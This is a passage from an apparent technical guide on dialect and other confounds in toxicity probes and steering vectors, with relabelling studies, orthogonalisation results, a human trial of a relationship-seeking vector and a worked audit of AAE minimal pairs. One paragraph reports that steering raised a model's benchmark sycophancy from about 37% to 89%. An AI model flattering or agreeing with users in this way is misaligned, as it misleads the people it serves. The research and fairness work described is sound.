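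Sen and colleagues attribute the result to the many edits that changed the gendered word itself, which taught the classifiers to rely on that word. The classifiers may also have become more likely to flag any text, so comparing them at matched thresholds would be fairer. A mixture of edits, including some that inserted a negation or changed the emotion, worked better on one set of hate-speech tests. The developer should also include harmless texts that keep the gendered word.

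### Relabelling with better context

Crossing and pairing do not correct labels that annotators got wrong. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared relabelling with automatic methods on the Twitter abusive-language dataset.

One automatic method trained the main classifier together with a model that used only the tweet's estimated dialect. The dialect model learned the predictions that dialect could explain, and the researchers then discarded it. The other methods kept a third of the data. AFLite removed tweets that simple classifiers could easily classify, and dataset maps sorted tweets by how confidently and consistently a model learned their labels.

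The researchers used GPT-3 to translate African American English (AAE) tweets labelled toxic into mainstream English. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Training data or method | False positives, AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
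| Training with a dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Most automatic methods barely improved on the original data. Training on the hard third of the data reduced false positives on African American English, but the resulting classifier still flagged Black authors' tweets 1.84 times as often as white authors', compared with 1.74 times for the classifier trained on the original data. Relabelling gave the lowest ratio, 1.53.

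That does not prove the new labels were better. The procedure could only make AAE labels less toxic, so changing 954 randomly chosen AAE labels might also have reduced the flags. Three of the researchers checked 50 changes and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests about 150 of the 954 were wrong. The translations sometimes removed a disputed word along with the dialect, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you". Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, warn against using the method on real datasets and recommend recruiting AAE speakers.

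Having five people each relabel all 8,260 tweets, at 20 seconds per tweet, would take about 230 hours of work in total. A developer can start with a few hundred tweets to see how many labels change. The sample should include texts labelled harmless and texts in mainstream English, so that corrections can go in either direction. If speakers of the dialect aren't available, telling annotators which dialect a text is in is a weaker substitute.

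### Subtracting a nuisance direction

A developer who can't change the data can try to remove dialect from the control. The average difference in activations between the two sides of the minimal pairs gives an estimate of the dialect direction. After rescaling it to length 1 as ŵ, the developer replaces the trait vector v with

v′ = v − (v·ŵ)ŵ.

In the earlier example, v was 0.8u + 0.4w, where u is the toxicity direction and w is the dialect direction. If u and w are orthogonal and the estimate of w is perfect, v′ is 0.8u. If their cosine is c, the subtraction also removes a share c² of u's contribution to the score, which is 9% when c is 0.3 and 49% when c is 0.7.

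Errors in ŵ leave some of dialect's effect on the score in place. If ŵ has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and u is orthogonal to both, 19% of the effect remains (1 − 0.9²). Subtraction needs no retraining, but it removes only the linear part of the confound. It also removes anything else that consistently distinguishes the pairs, such as spelling or length. Tsujimura and Tagade's subtraction of source directions had similar limits.

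*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds a dialect direction instead of removing one. The researchers computed it from 7,000 pairs and used it to steer six models toward continuing AAE text in AAE. Steering raised the share of cases in which the models chose the AAE continuation from 30–44% to 50–66%. Three AAE speakers on the research team, who didn't know which text was steered, judged the steered continuation the better dialect match in 73% of comparisons and the original in 10%. This helps with generation but wouldn't repair a linear probe at the same layer, because adding the same vector to both versions of a text shifts their scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

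### Making trait vectors orthogonal

The same arithmetic can separate two or more trait vectors. In the Gram–Schmidt procedure, the developer keeps the first vector and subtracts from each later vector its projections on the vectors already processed. The order affects the result because only the first vector is guaranteed to stay unchanged.

Researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. *PERSONA* (2026) treats personality traits as approximately orthogonal directions that a developer can add and combine. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) compared three lists of traits in three families of models, using effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. Two established personality frameworks reached 97–99% of the maximum, and an improvised list reached 85%. Removing the remaining overlap with Gram–Schmidt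 orthogonalisation hardly changed the models' behaviour. This is unsurprising for the established frameworks, whose vectors were already nearly orthogonal. The improvised list is a more useful test because its vectors overlapped more.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, started from vectors that overlapped substantially. They steered two models up and down on each Big Five trait, using the original vectors and five adjusted versions, the strictest of which were completely orthogonal. GPT-4o-mini rated every trait from 1 to 5. Averaged over the five traits, the differences between steering up and steering down were:

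| | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Mistral, original | Mistral, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trait | 3.08 | 3.14 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| Most affected other trait | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 2.24 |

The side effects fell by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral, and remained almost as large as the intended effects. Fluency also fell, for example from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering increased extraversion, though the 4.9 comes from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper reports that strict orthogonality made steering much less effective, so it adjusted only pairs of vectors with a cosine above 0.5.

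Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are coupled inside the models, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also have produced some of the coupling. If it rates any warm, cheerful answer as agreeable, open and emotionally stable, no change to the vectors will separate those scores. Human raters who each score only one trait would help to distinguish the two explanations. Until such ratings exist, the developer should measure side effects in the output.

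### Testing the control with people

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a vector much more thoroughly. They trained it to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking, which included being warm, expressing emotion and disclosing things about itself. In a calibration study, 297 people read and held conversations at different steering strengths. They rated relationship-seeking on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and language quality on three others. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, while coherence showed no clear linear trend.

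In the main trial, 2,028 people in the UK signed up to talk to the model every weekday for four weeks, each with the steering vector set to one of five strengths. They found the moderately relationship-seeking version most appealing. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. A developer who tested the vector in a single session would have overestimated its lasting appeal.

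The scales for side effects were too narrow to show that the vector changed only relationship-seeking. On automated benchmarks, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the trial's effects on attachment could therefore come from sycophancy. One of the largest effects was that people saw the steered model as more of a friend than a tool, but the calibration study had used the same contrast to define the target, so this result partly repeats the check that the vector worked.

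At the study's pay rate of £12 an hour, twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each cost £20 to £40 per person, or roughly £40,000 to £80,000 for the trial before surveys and bonuses. A calibration study costs far less, and most developers could add scales for neighbouring traits such as flattery. They should run it with the system prompt the product will use. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences correspond to how well probes and steering work.

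### Correlations that belong to the trait

All these repairs can remove part of the trait from the measurement if the attribute belongs to the trait. Hedges correlate with low assertiveness because people use them to express doubt, so removing their influence would leave little to measure.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. Replacing the director's name in a film review doesn't change whether the review is positive, so the name is irrelevant. Removing "not" can reverse the meaning, so "not" is necessary, although it isn't sufficient to make a review negative.

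They tested the difference on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing information about added exclamation marks from a model's representations had little effect on accuracy, but removing information about how many words the two sentences shared, which is often relevant to the answer, reduced it sharply. Models were also still sensitive to shared words after balancing. Those trained on balanced examples with many shared words did badly on examples with few.

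*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "spurious". An attribute can be uninformative, meaning that knowing it doesn't help predict the label across the dataset, or the label can be invariant to it, meaning that the label stays the same when only the attribute changes. Balancing the dataset makes the attribute uninformative, and minimal pairs test whether the label is invariant to it.

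The developer can use the written definition to decide which attributes to remove. To test an attribute, they take a range of texts, change only that attribute, and label both versions using the definition. If the label never changes, the developer should balance the attribute across labels or subtract it. If the label sometimes changes, they should keep the attribute and add examples in which it occurs with both labels. If careful readers of the definition disagree about the label, the developer should add a sentence to the definition before altering the data.

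| Trait, as defined | Attribute | Can changing it alone change the label? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: insults or drives people away | AAE grammar | No | Balance or subtract |
| Toxicity: insults or drives people away | Swearing | Sometimes | Add friendly swearing and polite insults |
| Toxicity: contains rude words | Swearing | Yes | Keep it and rename the trait "profanity" |
| Assertiveness: expresses confidence | Hedges | Yes | Keep |
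| Assertiveness: expresses confidence | Formal layout | No | Balance or subtract |
| Sycophancy: agrees with a user who is wrong | Agreement | Yes | Add agreement with users who are right |

Subtracting even an irrelevant attribute can be risky. AAE grammar doesn't make a text toxic, but some insults may exist only in AAE, and a model may represent them partly along the dialect direction. Balancing the dataset with real toxic texts in AAE is safer because the classifier can still learn those insults.

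### An audit of 200 pairs

Suppose a developer has a toxicity probe and defines toxicity as insulting someone or driving people away. AAE speakers write 200 harmless messages and a mainstream version of each. A second group of speakers confirms that the meanings match and that both versions are harmless under the definition. Before running the probe, the developer decides to accept a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the false-positive rates for the two versions.

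The invented results below include a second audit, with 200 new pairs, after a repair.

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags both versions | 8 | 7 |
| Flags only the AAE version | 26 | 9 |
| Flags only the mainstream version | 4 | 5 |
| Flags neither | 162 | 179 |
| False-positive rate, AAE | 17% | 8% |
| False-positive rate, mainstream | 6% | 6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 11 | 2 |
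| 95% interval for the gap | 5.9 to 16.1 | −1.7 to 5.7 |

Only the pairs with different results affect the gap. If b is the number in which the probe flags only the AAE version, c the number in which it flags only the mainstream version, and n the number of pairs, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the first audit, the gap is 22/200 = 0.11 and the standard error is 0.026, so the interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.026. The whole interval is above the limit, so the probe fails.

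To choose a repair, the developer asks AAE speakers to recheck 100 AAE training texts with toxic labels. They overturn 30 of the labels, which points to a labelling confound, so the developer has them relabel the rest and retrains the probe. If they had overturned only two or three, the developer would have looked for more harmless AAE texts instead.

The second audit is inconclusive because the estimated gap is within the limit but the interval extends past it, to 5.7. With 400 pairs and the same rates, the interval would have been −0.6 to 4.6, and the developer could have accepted the probe. If the speakers have no time to write more pairs, the developer should narrow the claim to "detects toxicity in mainstream English" and also keep the probe from making decisions about AAE text, since changing the name alone would not protect AAE speakers.

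A probe that never flagged anything would pass this audit, so the developer also needs to test the probe on toxic texts in both dialects. If it caught 85 of 100 toxic AAE texts before the relabelling and 60 afterwards, the relabelling would have reduced false positives but also made the probe miss 25 more toxic texts.

### What to document

Anyone who reuses the dataset needs enough information to repeat these checks. The documentation should include the full definition, with the rules for difficult cases, and the exact question that annotators answered. It should also list the sources of the texts, the search terms the developer used, and the number of texts for each combination of trait, dialect, register and topic. Another developer can use those counts to spot a sampling confound before training.

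The developer should publish each annotator's individual votes, with an anonymous identifier and a note of whether that person knows the dialect, so that others can find labelling confounds. Mire and colleagues note how little is known about who annotates most reward datasets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* sets a better example by reporting that its three annotators were native AAE speakers from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, that none was from the South, and that the texts cover only the register of social media. A developer building a probe for formal emails or for Southern speakers would therefore know to collect new pairs first.
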